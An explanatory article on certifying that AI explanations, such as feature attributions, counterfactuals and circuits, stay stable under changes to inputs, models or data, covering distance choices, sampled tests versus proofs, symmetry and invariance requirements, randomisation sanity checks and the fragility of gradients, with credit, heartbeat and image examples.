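# Certifying that explanations of AI decisions stay stable when inputs or models change

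## What it means to certify an explanation

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that gives reasons for a model's outputs, such as the facts that counted against a loan applicant or the region of a scan behind a diagnosis. Certifying an explanation means proving that it will change by no more than a stated amount when the input, the model or the data changes within stated limits. Researchers began looking for such proofs after repeatedly finding that explanations shifted under changes that did not affect the decision.

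Suppose a bank refuses a loan and gives low income as the main reason. The applicant corrects a small error in the monthly rent she reported and applies again. The bank refuses her again, but now the main reason is her short credit history. The main reason could also change if she changed nothing but the bank retrained its model on newer records. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* that if she has spent the time since the refusal raising her income, and the updated model weighs her credit score instead, the effort may do little for her next application.

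To measure how often this happens, they trained neural networks on 9,871 records of loan applicants, retrained them on the same records with a little random noise added, and compared the three most important features before and after. For explanations based on plain gradients (how fast the output changes as each feature changes), only about half of the top three features stayed in the top three with the same sign, and all three matched for 7% of applicants. The old and new networks were about equally accurate. But the comparison covered all test applicants, including some whose decisions may have changed too.

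Sometimes an explanation changes even though the model and the input stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, whose credit application a model rejects with high confidence. The first run of SHAP, the explanation software, lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and application lists her savings, checking account and credit history. The lists differ because SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by filling in the other features from a random sample of other people's records, and the second run drew a different sample.

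### The kinds of explanation

SHAP produces a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance to the output. Attributions are the most common kind of explanation, and most early certificates concern them.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. For a rejected application, it could be the same application with $4,000 more income, which the model would have approved. When the applicant can make the change, the explanation amounts to recourse.

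A sufficient feature set is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, however the other features vary within a stated range. *FAME* (2026) presents a method for computing such sets in neural networks and calls them abductive explanations, the term logicians use.

A circuit is a small part of a network, made of neurons or the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look for the part of an image classifier that recognises crocodiles. They start from a set of crocodile pictures, and swapping a few of these for equally good ones can change the circuit they find.

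### The general statement

Write E(θ, x) for the explanation that a method gives for input x when the model has parameters θ. Let T be a set of changed inputs and M a set of changed parameters. The explanation is certifiably stable if someone can prove that

D( E(θ, x), E(θ′, x′) ) ≤ τ for every x′ in T and every θ′ in M,

where D is a distance between explanations and τ is the largest change that anyone is willing to accept. The formulation closest to this in the literature comes from Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, who define robustness to changed inputs and robustness to changed parameters separately. Putting M equal to the single setting θ gives the first, and putting T equal to the single input x gives the second. For circuits, a dataset takes the place of x, and T becomes a set of edited datasets.

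The formula is a template that has no definite meaning until someone specifies the explanation method, the perturbation set (T and M together), the distance and the threshold.

The explanation method has to be a definite procedure. The formula as written does not cover Alice's case, since neither x nor θ changed. A method that draws random samples must either fix its random seed or count the seed among the things that may vary. The procedure also needs to be specified because some certification techniques replace the original method with a more stable variant. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies maps of important pixels, and each certified map is a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The guarantee covers that vote, not the map the original method would have drawn from the clean image.

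The proof covers only changes within the perturbation set. Wicker and colleagues use boxes, in which each input feature may move by up to a set amount, or each weight by up to a set percentage of its value. Boxes suit measurement error and small tampering, but figures from Meyer and colleagues suggest that they suit retraining less well. Using life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization, Meyer and colleagues updated a network with newer records in two ways. Continuing to train the old network moved its parameters by a distance of 1.53 and its gradients by 0.12. Training again from scratch moved the parameters by 3.50 but the gradients by only 0.15. A box containing the retrained network would have to be large, and the distance in parameters would be a poor guide to how far the explanation had moved. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and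 Lee (2023) measure a change of model by the largest difference it makes to any prediction, rather than by its parameters.

The threshold can be a fixed number, or it can be proportional to the size of the change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the mathematical properties that researchers have asked of explanations, notes that a fixed threshold still permits an abrupt jump if the jump is small enough, while a proportional one forces two explanations together as their inputs approach each other. For yes-or-no explanations, such as whether a neuron belongs to a circuit, the natural threshold is zero. One can then fix the threshold τ and look for the largest change that the explanation provably withstands, which is called the certified radius. A circuit with a certified radius of five stays the same under any combination of up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions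 in the dataset.

### How the distance decides the verdict

Of the four choices, the distance is where a certificate can most easily go wrong. Suppose an explanation scores a model's two features, income and credit history, at (0.6, 0.4) before an edit and (0.4, 0.6) afterwards. A common measure is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of scores point in the same direction. In this case it is 0.48 divided by 0.52, or about 0.92. A bank that accepts anything above 0.9 can certify the explanation as stable, even though the top feature has changed from income to credit history. The explanation would fail if the bank required the top feature to stay the same. American law requires creditors to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts, so checking the top feature seems better for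 credit decisions.

The same thing happens with real data. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and the same applicants from a public credit dataset, and counted how often two runs disagreed by more than a benchmark built from randomly generated explanations. The share of such disagreements rounded to 0% when measured by the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, but was between 10% and 65% when measured by which features made the top three, depending on the model and sampling method. In one setting, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. A certificate for the straight-line distance could therefore be valid there without ruling out changes in the top features that applicants would notice.

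Rankings can mislead in the other direction. If two features score 0.301 and 0.300, a negligible shift swaps them, and the ranking distance registers a change even though the model's reliance on each feature has hardly changed. Some researchers therefore report several measures. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which tracks a credit model's explanations from year to year, reports cosine similarity, agreement in ranking and overlap among the top features. Anyone certifying an explanation has to choose one of these measures or prove a bound for each.

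### Stable predictions and stable explanations

The formula does not include the model's decision. Most concerns about unstable explanations involve cases where the decision stays the same but the explanation changes, and Anani and colleagues describe the problem as the same prediction with a different attribution map. A certificate can be limited to these cases by keeping in T only the inputs that receive the original prediction. Wicker and colleagues do not add this restriction and bound the explanation over all of T. Their guarantee is harder to satisfy and implies the restricted one.

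A stable decision doesn't guarantee a stable explanation, or the reverse. A prediction is robust if every input within some distance of x gets the same decision. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification for neural networks, calls the largest such distance the maximal safe radius. Alice's refusal could have a large safe radius while the reasons given for it still depended on the random draw. Conversely, an explanation can stay the same while the decision changes. A simple scorecard multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the same list of weights for every applicant, so a gradient explanation of the score never changes, but a one-dollar difference can move an applicant near the cut-off from refusal to approval. An auditor who wants both guarantees therefore needs a separate proof for each.

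Kwiatkowska and Zhang also use the phrase "robust explanation" for a sufficient feature set, because the prediction stays the same under any allowed change to the features left out. The phrase can mislead, because this guarantee covers the prediction given the explanation and doesn't guarantee that the method would return the same set of features for a slightly different applicant.

### Why a clean test is not a certificate

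The easy way to check stability is to test it. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 random small edits to an application, reruns the explanation each time, and finds that the top feature never changes. If the failure rate, meaning the share of such edits that change the top feature, were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3%. Medical researchers use the same method when nobody in a drug trial has a suspected side effect. With n patients, the upper limit on the side effect's rate is about 3/n, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that the drug is harmless.

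The auditor's 0.3% is a rate that depends on how the auditor draws edits, and it does not bound the worst case. If one edit in 10,000 changes the top feature, 1,000 random draws will miss all such edits about nine times in ten. Somebody who wants a particular explanation to appear will search for an edit that produces it instead of drawing at random.

Several well-known stability measures are sampled tests in this sense. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation's sensitivity as the largest change that any small edit to the input can cause, but estimates it by random sampling. The largest change in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, so the estimate can make an explanation look more stable than it is. A certificate needs an upper bound on the true maximum. For counterfactuals, *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual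 Explanations* (2021) defines instability as the expected distance between the advice for an input and the advice for a slightly altered copy. This average can stay low even when the advice for a few people changes greatly.

The word "certification" is not a reliable guide either. It appears in the subtitle of *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* by Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), but the paper's protocol adds random noise to each input ten times and averages the change in the explanation. Even if none of the ten trials failed, the true failure rate could still be about 26%.

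Randomised smoothing also draws random samples, but unlike a test, it gives a guarantee that covers inputs it never sampled. In the pixel method of Anani and colleagues, the computer adds noise to the image many times, reruns the attribution each time, and marks a pixel as important if it ranks among the top pixels in more than a set share of the runs. A theorem then shows that this verdict is the same for every image within a certain distance of the original. Sampling is used only to estimate the share, which leaves a small chance, chosen in advance, that the estimate is wrong. By contrast, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses sampling to estimate the share of random changes under which a prediction holds. This estimate is statistically sound and has a stated margin of error, but it is closer to the auditor's 0.3% than to a proof covering every case.

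### Sound, complete, or no answer

A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. Soundness makes a certificate worth having. Completeness is desirable but usually takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the exact worst case, which is often infeasible for a neural network of realistic size.

Most practical procedures are incomplete because they compare the threshold with an upper bound on the worst change, not with the worst change itself. Suppose the explanation can change by at most 0.08 and the threshold is 0.10. A procedure that can only show the change to be below 0.15 will issue no certificate, even though the explanation is stable. Wicker and colleagues state that their bounds are sound but incomplete, and computing them takes about as much computation as four ordinary passes through the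 network. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of instability. Establishing instability requires an actual edit that changes the explanation by more than the threshold.

Besides "stable" and "unstable", a certification method can return a third answer, "undecided". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) sorts input features into those for which the verifier has proved the prediction safe, those for which it has found a change that alters the prediction, and those for which it could establish neither. With a complete verifier, the last group would be empty. Smoothing methods similarly abstain from classifying a pixel or neuron when the majority is not clear enough. Abstaining keeps the remaining certified results reliable, but a method that abstained on every pixel would be useless.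 Abstentions therefore have to be reported, and Anani and colleagues give the percentage of pixels certified along with the maps.

### The explanation that never changes

Suppose a bank's system gives "income" as the explanation for every decision, whatever the application contains and whatever model is running. The distance between any two of its explanations is zero, so it trivially passes every stability test, for any perturbation set, distance measure or threshold. Yeh and colleagues call the least sensitive explanation a "vacuous constant explanation", and *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) concludes that sensitivity should never be the only measure. Sufficient feature sets have a similar problem. The set of all features is always sufficient, as *FAME* notes, because no feature is left to vary.

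Milder forms of the constant explanation can turn up by accident. Ralinirina and colleagues tested explanations of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. Their highest robustness score, 0.978 out of 1, went to SHAP on a model so confident that SHAP sometimes gave every feature a score of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, they had added a tiny constant to each score, which turns a list of zeros into a list of equal scores, and two such lists agree perfectly. Hwang and colleagues found a subtler case. Replacing SHAP's random sample of other applicants with a fixed summary of them made repeated runs agree much better. But on the large credit dataset, the top three features then differed from those computed with the full data by more than the random benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The summary arguably defines a different quantity, so calling its results wrong may be too strong,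 but they were steadier without being closer to what the full data gave.

A stability certificate also needs evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reflects what the model computes. Yeh and colleagues showed that a moderate amount of averaging over nearby inputs can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful. Past some point, though, making an explanation more stable must make it less accurate, because models do treat some neighbouring inputs differently. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits inputs by whether the second feature is above or below 3. Two almost identical inputs can fall on either side of that threshold and go down different branches, where the tree applies different rules. The correct explanations of these inputs therefore differ, and a certificate that required them to agree would certify at least one incorrect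 explanation.

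## Which changes should alter an explanation and which should not

A good certificate covers only changes that should not alter the explanation, which excludes moving an input from one branch of a decision tree to another. The clearest examples leave the model's computation as it was, such as when a hospital starts recording temperatures in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius and adjusts its model to match. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule for such cases, called input invariance, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. The rule is that an explanation should be as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is, so a transformation that doesn't affect the model shouldn't change the explanation.

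### Shifting a feature

Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, 3), the output is 5 and the gradient is (2, 1). If someone moves the zero point of the first feature's scale so that its readings are 2 higher, the same case becomes (3, 3). Because that feature has a weight of 2, they subtract 4 from the model's output to compensate. The output and gradient are then the same as before. But gradient-times-input, a common explanation method that multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, changes from (2, 3) to (6, 3). The top feature is now the first instead of the second, although the model treats the case the same way.

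Kindermans and colleagues found the same effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on pixels coded from 0 to 1, then made a second network for pixels coded from −1 to 0 by changing only the constants in the first layer. The two networks had the same predictions and raw gradients for every image, but their gradient-times-input maps differed.

Whether integrated gradients passed depended on its reference input. The method adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the real input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. It failed with a reference of all zeros, because zero means black on one scale and white on the other. It passed with a reference filled with the darkest value in the data, since that value shifts with the data, but this reference failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of the same amount everywhere. Of the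 attribution methods tested, only PatternAttribution withstood every shift. It computes its reference from how the features vary together, which adding a constant cannot affect.

Anyone who controls the shift can also choose the explanation. In the example above, gradient-times-input returns (0, 10) if the shifted input is (0, 10), which is the desired explanation divided by the gradient. Shifting the case by (−1, 7) produces that input, and subtracting 5 from the model's output keeps the answer at 5. Kindermans and colleagues used this method to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, capping the shift at 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible.

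Raw gradients are not a safe choice either. If we measure the first feature in units half the size, its value doubles to 2 and its weight halves to 1. The gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1), while gradient-times-input stays at (2, 3). Each method gives the same explanation under one harmless change of scale but not under the other, so a claim of input invariance means little unless it specifies the transformations.

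### Moving the parts of an input

Other harmless changes rearrange an input. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) consider a heartbeat trace with 187 time steps, which a network labels normal or abnormal. Starting the recording slightly earlier shifts the trace, and they let values pushed off one end reappear at the other. They built the network to give the same output for all 187 shifts. These shifts form a symmetry group, meaning that combining any two gives a shift in the set, and each shift can be undone by a shift in the set.

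An explanation is invariant if it stays the same when any transformation in the group is applied to the input, and equivariant if it changes correspondingly. Which behaviour is right depends on the kind of explanation. A list of the training heartbeats that most influenced the network should be invariant, while an attribution should be equivariant, so that when a spike moves, its high scores move with it.

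When an input shifts in time, its explanation should shift with it, and a stability test has to account for this. Suppose a four-step trace, (0, 5, 1, 0), has attribution scores of (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0). If the signal arrives one step later, the trace becomes (0, 0, 5, 1) and the correct scores become (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2). An auditor who compared the two lists of scores directly would find a cosine similarity of only 0.24 and reject a correct explanation. The auditor has to shift the old scores by one step before comparing them.

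Crabbé and van der Schaar turn this into two scores for an explanation method e, an input x and a group G:

Invariance = average over g in G of s( e(gx), e(x) )

Equivariance = average over g in G of s( e(gx), g e(x) )

Here gx is the transformed input, and s measures similarity, using cosine similarity for numerical scores and the share of matching entries for yes-or-no explanations. A score of 1 is perfect. Because the score is an average, it can stay high despite a bad failure. If 186 of the 187 shifts gave complete agreement and one gave a similarity of zero, it would still be 0.995. With so few shifts, an auditor could try them all and report the lowest similarity instead, which would amount to a proof for that heartbeat.

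Trying every transformation is impossible for larger groups. One of their models recognises three-dimensional objects from 1,000 points listed in any order, and the number of possible orders has more than 2,500 digits. They therefore drew 50 random orders for each of 1,000 test objects. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of N such draws misses the true average by t or more at 2 exp(−Nt²/2). With 50,000 draws, the chance of an error of 0.02 or more is below one in 10,000. With the 50 draws for a single object, the bound for the same error is above 1 and so gives no information. The sampled score therefore measures a method's average performance precisely but gives little information about any one explanation.

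### Guarantees from algebra

Some methods need no sampling, because their equivariance or invariance follows from the model's. The gradient is the simplest case. If f(gx) = f(x) for every input, the chain rule gives

∇f(gx) = (g⁻¹)ᵀ ∇f(x),

where g is written as a matrix and (g⁻¹)ᵀ is its inverse, transposed. When g only rearranges features, or rotates or reflects the input, that matrix equals g itself, and the gradient moves exactly as the input does. When g doubles a feature, the matrix halves the gradient, which is what happened with the change of units above.

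Methods that multiply gradients by feature values face a stricter condition. Multiplying entry by entry gives the same result whether the features are rearranged before or after the multiplication, but this isn't true of a rotation that mixes features. The reference input must also be unchanged by every transformation, as a blank trace is. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove similar results for other kinds of explanation, but all of these results assume an exactly symmetric model.

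| Explanation | What it should do | When it provably does |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Move with the input | The transformations are rearrangements, rotations or reflections |
| Integrated gradients, gradient-times-input, or replacing one feature at a time with a reference value | Move with the input | The transformations only rearrange features, and leave the reference unchanged |
| Influential training examples, computed from the model's loss | Stay the same | Always |
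| Influential training examples or human-named concepts, computed from an internal layer | Stay the same | The transformations leave that layer's output unchanged |

These guarantees hold for every input and every member of the group, permit no change, and require no computation. In these respects they are stronger than almost any numerical certificate, but their perturbation set is unusually narrow because it contains only exact symmetries and no noise.

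Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the theory on heartbeats, molecules, three-dimensional objects, film reviews and images. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation fell short in every test because both fill in features from random references, which change under a transformation. In some failures on pictures of clothing, shifting the picture barely changed the network's prediction, but the similarity between the Gradient SHAP maps was 0.06 to 0.21.

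The condition on internal layers also affects researchers who study what happens inside a network. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into separate features. If that activity changes when an image rotates, an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs a different feature for the same object at each angle. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by assuming that rotating the input changes the activity through a roughly linear transformation, which the autoencoder can take into account.

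### Repair by averaging

A method without a guarantee can get one by averaging. Compute the explanation for every transformed version of the input and take the mean:

e_inv(x) = average over g in G of e(gx).

Averaging the explanations for all transformed versions of an input gives the same result even if someone transforms the input first, because the same explanations enter the average in a different order. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied this to concept-based explanations on heartbeat and clothing data. Invariance rose steadily as they included more transformations and became perfect once they included all of them.

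This formula would make attributions useless, because averaging a correct heartbeat map over all 187 shifts gives every time step the same score, which is the constant explanation again. To make an attribution equivariant, one has to undo each transformation on the map before averaging. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, a type of image model, averages in this way over small spatial transformations to filter out artefacts of the model's architecture.

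Even where the simple average is the right one to use, the averaged explanation describes the whole family of shifted traces, not just the one the cardiologist is reading. For a concept such as "premature ventricular beat", it gives the share of shifted copies in which the detector found the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore prefer methods that are invariant by design and treat averaging as a fallback.

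### Models that are nearly symmetric

Few models in use are exactly symmetric. Many image networks end by flattening their internal grid into a list, which makes position matter, and engineers compensate by training on shifted copies of the data. When Crabbé and van der Schaar trained such networks this way on heartbeat and clothing data, the predictions became almost invariant, but the attributions were still far from equivariant. In a network with a strong built-in bias towards ignoring rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients lost their equivariance.

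A model's predictions can be almost symmetric while its gradients are not, because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 that repeats every 0.001 units to a symmetric model changes the prediction by at most 0.001, but the ripple's slope reaches about 6.3, enough to overwhelm the original gradient. A test showing that predictions hardly change under a symmetry therefore does not guarantee that gradients respect that symmetry. How much an explanation suffers depends on the method. On images from a dataset the rotation-tolerant network was not trained on, integrated gradients had an average equivariance of 0.87. Among the methods that find influential training examples, influence functions, which work from the loss, had an invariance of 0.99, while a method that compares images by the output of an early layer had only 0.64.

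Methods that remove features still have a weaker guarantee. Lin and colleagues proved that if two models' predictions differ by at most ε on every input, their Shapley attributions differ by at most 2√d × ε in straight-line distance, where d is the number of features. This result assumes that removed features are replaced with reference values. The second model can be the original model applied to a shifted trace. If shifting doesn't change the reference, the attribution of a shifted trace is then within 2√d × ε of the original trace's attribution shifted by the same amount. With 187 time steps and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.027. However, ε must hold on every input, including traces with stretches blanked out, and a test on real heartbeats doesn't establish that.

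Another option is to make the model symmetric. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) does this without retraining, by averaging a trained model's predictions over transformed inputs. For the heartbeat network, this would take 187 runs per prediction. The exact theorems would then apply, provided the hospital uses the averaged model. For large groups of transformations, the method averages over a random sample, so the symmetry is only approximate and the problem with gradients can return.

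A method that takes less compute first moves each input into a standard position, for instance by shifting a trace until its tallest peak comes first. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) warns that such methods can make a continuous model discontinuous. If two peaks are almost equally tall, a tiny change in either can switch which one comes first, and the output may jump. The repair would then achieve exact symmetry but reduce stability under small numerical changes, which is a separate property. On the heartbeat data, explanations more sensitive to small perturbations tended to be less equivariant, but the correlation was between −0.23 and −0.62 depending on the method, so neither test can replace the other.

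Training can also push attributions towards equivariance. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier to rely on the same regions of a picture after a flip or a rotation. Their measure of overlap between the important regions before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. This is an improvement, but it is far from guaranteeing equivariance. Two earlier training methods, which matched gradient-based maps, left the overlap at 0.14 and 0.13. Jiao and colleagues caution that training two maps to agree need not make the model use the same evidence, because the maps may not reflect the evidence it uses.

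### Tables of features

Crabbé and van der Schaar leave out tabular data, the usual format in credit, because their definitions require data laid out on a structure such as a timeline, a grid or a graph. Swapping an applicant's age with her income produces nonsense, but some columns are interchangeable. If a couple applies for a loan and the model adds their two incomes, swapping the partners should swap the explanation's scores for those incomes. The paper's proofs for rearrangements don't depend on timelines, so they also cover this swap, as long as the reference input gives both partners the same income.

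*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes two symmetry requirements for interchangeable features. Weak symmetry requires equal scores when the features have equal values, while strong symmetry requires equal scores whatever their values. For a couple with incomes of 1 and 3, the gradient returns (1, 1), which satisfies strong symmetry, and gradient-times-input returns (1, 3), which violates it. But gradient-times-input would be more useful to the couple if they wanted to know whose income had helped more.

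Most harmless changes to a table are changes in how its data are recorded. Subtracting each column's average and dividing by its spread removes any shift or change of units before the data reach the model, so neither can affect explanations computed on the standardised columns. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalisation as a partial remedy for the same reason, but note that it would not protect against other transformations.

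It is harder to say whether an explanation should change when categories are coded differently. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) compares ways of grouping a continuous feature into ranges, and six plausible ways of coding race. Coding race as eight yes-or-no columns, for example, could spread its influence so thinly that none of the eight ranks among the most influential features. But a model trained on the new columns is usually a different function from the old one, and input invariance doesn't specify how far their explanations may differ. No symmetry theorem applies, so the bank still has some freedom to choose a coding that gives convenient explanations.

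Someone therefore has to decide which transformations count. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that this decision should define interpretability, since a stated symmetry can be tested, and they hypothesise that four symmetries are enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) replies that the proposal does not say how a violated symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. It adds that researchers who insist on symmetries people find natural may overlook structure in the model that doesn't respect them. Both objections seem fair for loan tables, where there are few natural symmetries and a model may treat two partners' incomes differently for reasons nobody anticipated.

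### Models with the same outputs

A bank might also rewrite its model in new software without changing any outputs. Implementation invariance requires that two models with equal outputs on all inputs receive the same explanation. Kindermans and colleagues started from this older requirement. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function the model computes.

Guided Backpropagation can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. It follows the gradient backwards through the network but discards negative signals. Suppose each internal unit passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. For positive inputs, one network computes x₁ + x₂, and another computes 3x₁ − 2x₁ + x₂ with a separate unit for each term. The two networks also agree on negative inputs. Guided Backpropagation scores the features (1, 1) in the first network but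 (3, 1) in the second, because it discards the −2.

Lin and colleagues distinguish weak from strong implementation invariance. The weak form requires equal explanations for two models that agree on every conceivable input, and all the feature-removal methods they study satisfy it. The strong form requires equal explanations even when the models agree only on realistic data. Only one of the methods guarantees this, the one that fills in the missing feature with values that are likely given the remaining features.

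If a table records income in two columns that always match, model A, which uses only the first column, and model B, which uses only the second, agree on every real applicant. For someone whose income is 4 units above average, replacing removed columns with the average gives Shapley scores of (4, 0) for A and (0, 4) for B. If the explanation method instead infers a missing column from the other one, removing a single column doesn't change either model's output, and the Shapley formula splits the credit equally, giving both models (2, 2).

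Strong invariance prevents a known form of cheating. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers altered models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from SHAP. Two models can agree on all realistic data and still get different explanations if the explanation method queries them on unrealistic inputs. Under strong invariance, changing a model's behavior only on unrealistic inputs does not affect its explanation. But the score of (2, 2) implies that model A uses a column it never reads, which would mislead an auditor checking whether a model reads a forbidden column. Inferring the missing values also weakens the guarantees against small changes in the input. Weak invariance seems a reasonable minimum for any explanation method, but the case for strong invariance depends on whether the auditor is more worried about a doctored model or a forbidden column.

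### Randomising the model

Guided Backpropagation passed the shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, producing identical maps for both networks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why passing can be a bad sign. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so an explanation of what it learned ought to change drastically. The Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

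In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that stays the same after this change cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels. In their example, if diagnoses are randomly reassigned to CT scans and the explanation doesn't change, it did not depend on the diagnosis.

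Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several layers were randomized, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because these methods multiply by the input, whatever the weights are. Lin and colleagues later ran the weight test on feature-removal methods, which passed.

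Requiring an explanation to change when the model's weights are randomised is compatible with implementation invariance. That rule applies only to networks with the same outputs, and randomising the weights normally changes the outputs. The requirement does limit how much stability is desirable. If a certificate showed that an explanation stayed stable across a set of weights large enough to include randomised networks, it would be evidence against the explanation.

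The check has serious flaws, however, as a way of ranking methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that it favors maps that differ before and after randomization, and that pure noise differs from everything. They prove that uncorrelated random maps score close to the best possible result under the usual similarity measure. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the check. When Binder and colleagues blurred regions of the image and compared the effect on the prediction with each map's scores, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients.

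They also argue that a faithful explanation should partly survive the check. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake behind a fish, no set of weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it. The lake should therefore score near zero whether or not the upper layers are randomised. In some networks the signal can also bypass a randomised layer through a shortcut connection. If the outputs change little as a result, the explanation shouldn't change much either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. The lake argument casts doubt on "necessary", at least when only the upper layers are random, though "not sufficient" is clearly right. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites these shortcomings and uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic.

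The result of the randomisation test can depend on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and networks trained to label them by one object or the other. A correct map should highlight the object that determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the randomisation test on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

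## Why attributions shift, and bounds based on smoothness

Plain gradients follow a model's rearrangement symmetries and pass the randomisation tests, but a tiny edit to the input can change them completely. A gradient is the slope of a neural network's output, and that slope can change abruptly between nearby inputs.

Suppose a model scores a couple by the higher of their two incomes, measured in tens of thousands of dollars. If the incomes are 3.00 and 2.99, the score is 3.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first partner's income gets all the credit. If a correction raises the second income by $200, to 3.01, the score rises only to 3.01, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and all the credit moves to the second partner's income.

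A network can compute this maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU, the most common kind of unit, replaces negative values with zero, as in the Guided Backpropagation example. If its input is w times a feature, its gradient with respect to that feature is zero on one side of the kink at zero and w on the other. An edit that crosses the kink changes the gradient by w, however small the edit is.

A softplus is a rounded ReLU:

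softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)).

The sharpness β sets how tightly the softplus bends. Its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1, at a rate of at most β/4. If the unit receives w times a feature, the chain rule multiplies this rate by w twice, so the gradient changes at a rate of at most βw²/4. With β = 10, the couple's gradient goes from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). Each score moves by 0.05, the most that a rate of 10/4 allows for an edit of 0.02. The top feature still changes, but the scores now show the two incomes matter about equally.

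With many features, these rates of change form a matrix called the Hessian, and a small edit δ changes the gradient by roughly the Hessian times δ. "Curvature" is an informal name for the Hessian's magnitude. A linear model has zero curvature, so its gradient is the same at every input.

### The early experiments

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested three attribution methods on 512 images that a network had classified correctly. The methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the output's difference from a reference back through the layers. When every pixel was randomly moved up or down by 8 brightness levels, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, on average, for each method. The overall shape of the attribution maps mostly stayed the same.

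Deliberate edits of the same size changed the explanations far more. Ghorbani and colleagues adjusted each image step by step to lower the scores of its top pixels or to move the centre of the map, and kept only edited images whose label did not change. In one picture of a truck, the explanation moved to a cloud above the truck. Edits also changed explanations that list influential training images. On average, only two of the top five training images remained after an edit.

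The labels could stay the same because the explanation and the prediction are sensitive to different edits. In a separate test on 1,000 small images, the direction that most changed the explanation was often roughly at right angles to the one that most changed the prediction. The number of pixels also matters. If a unit's weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over d pixels, changing each pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the unit's input by ε√d. For 10,000 pixels, that shift is 100 times the change to each pixel.

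Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the attribution methods were broken. Each gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its image, and the maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two images. If so, a more stable explanation requires either a smoother network or an explanation of something other than the network's local slope.

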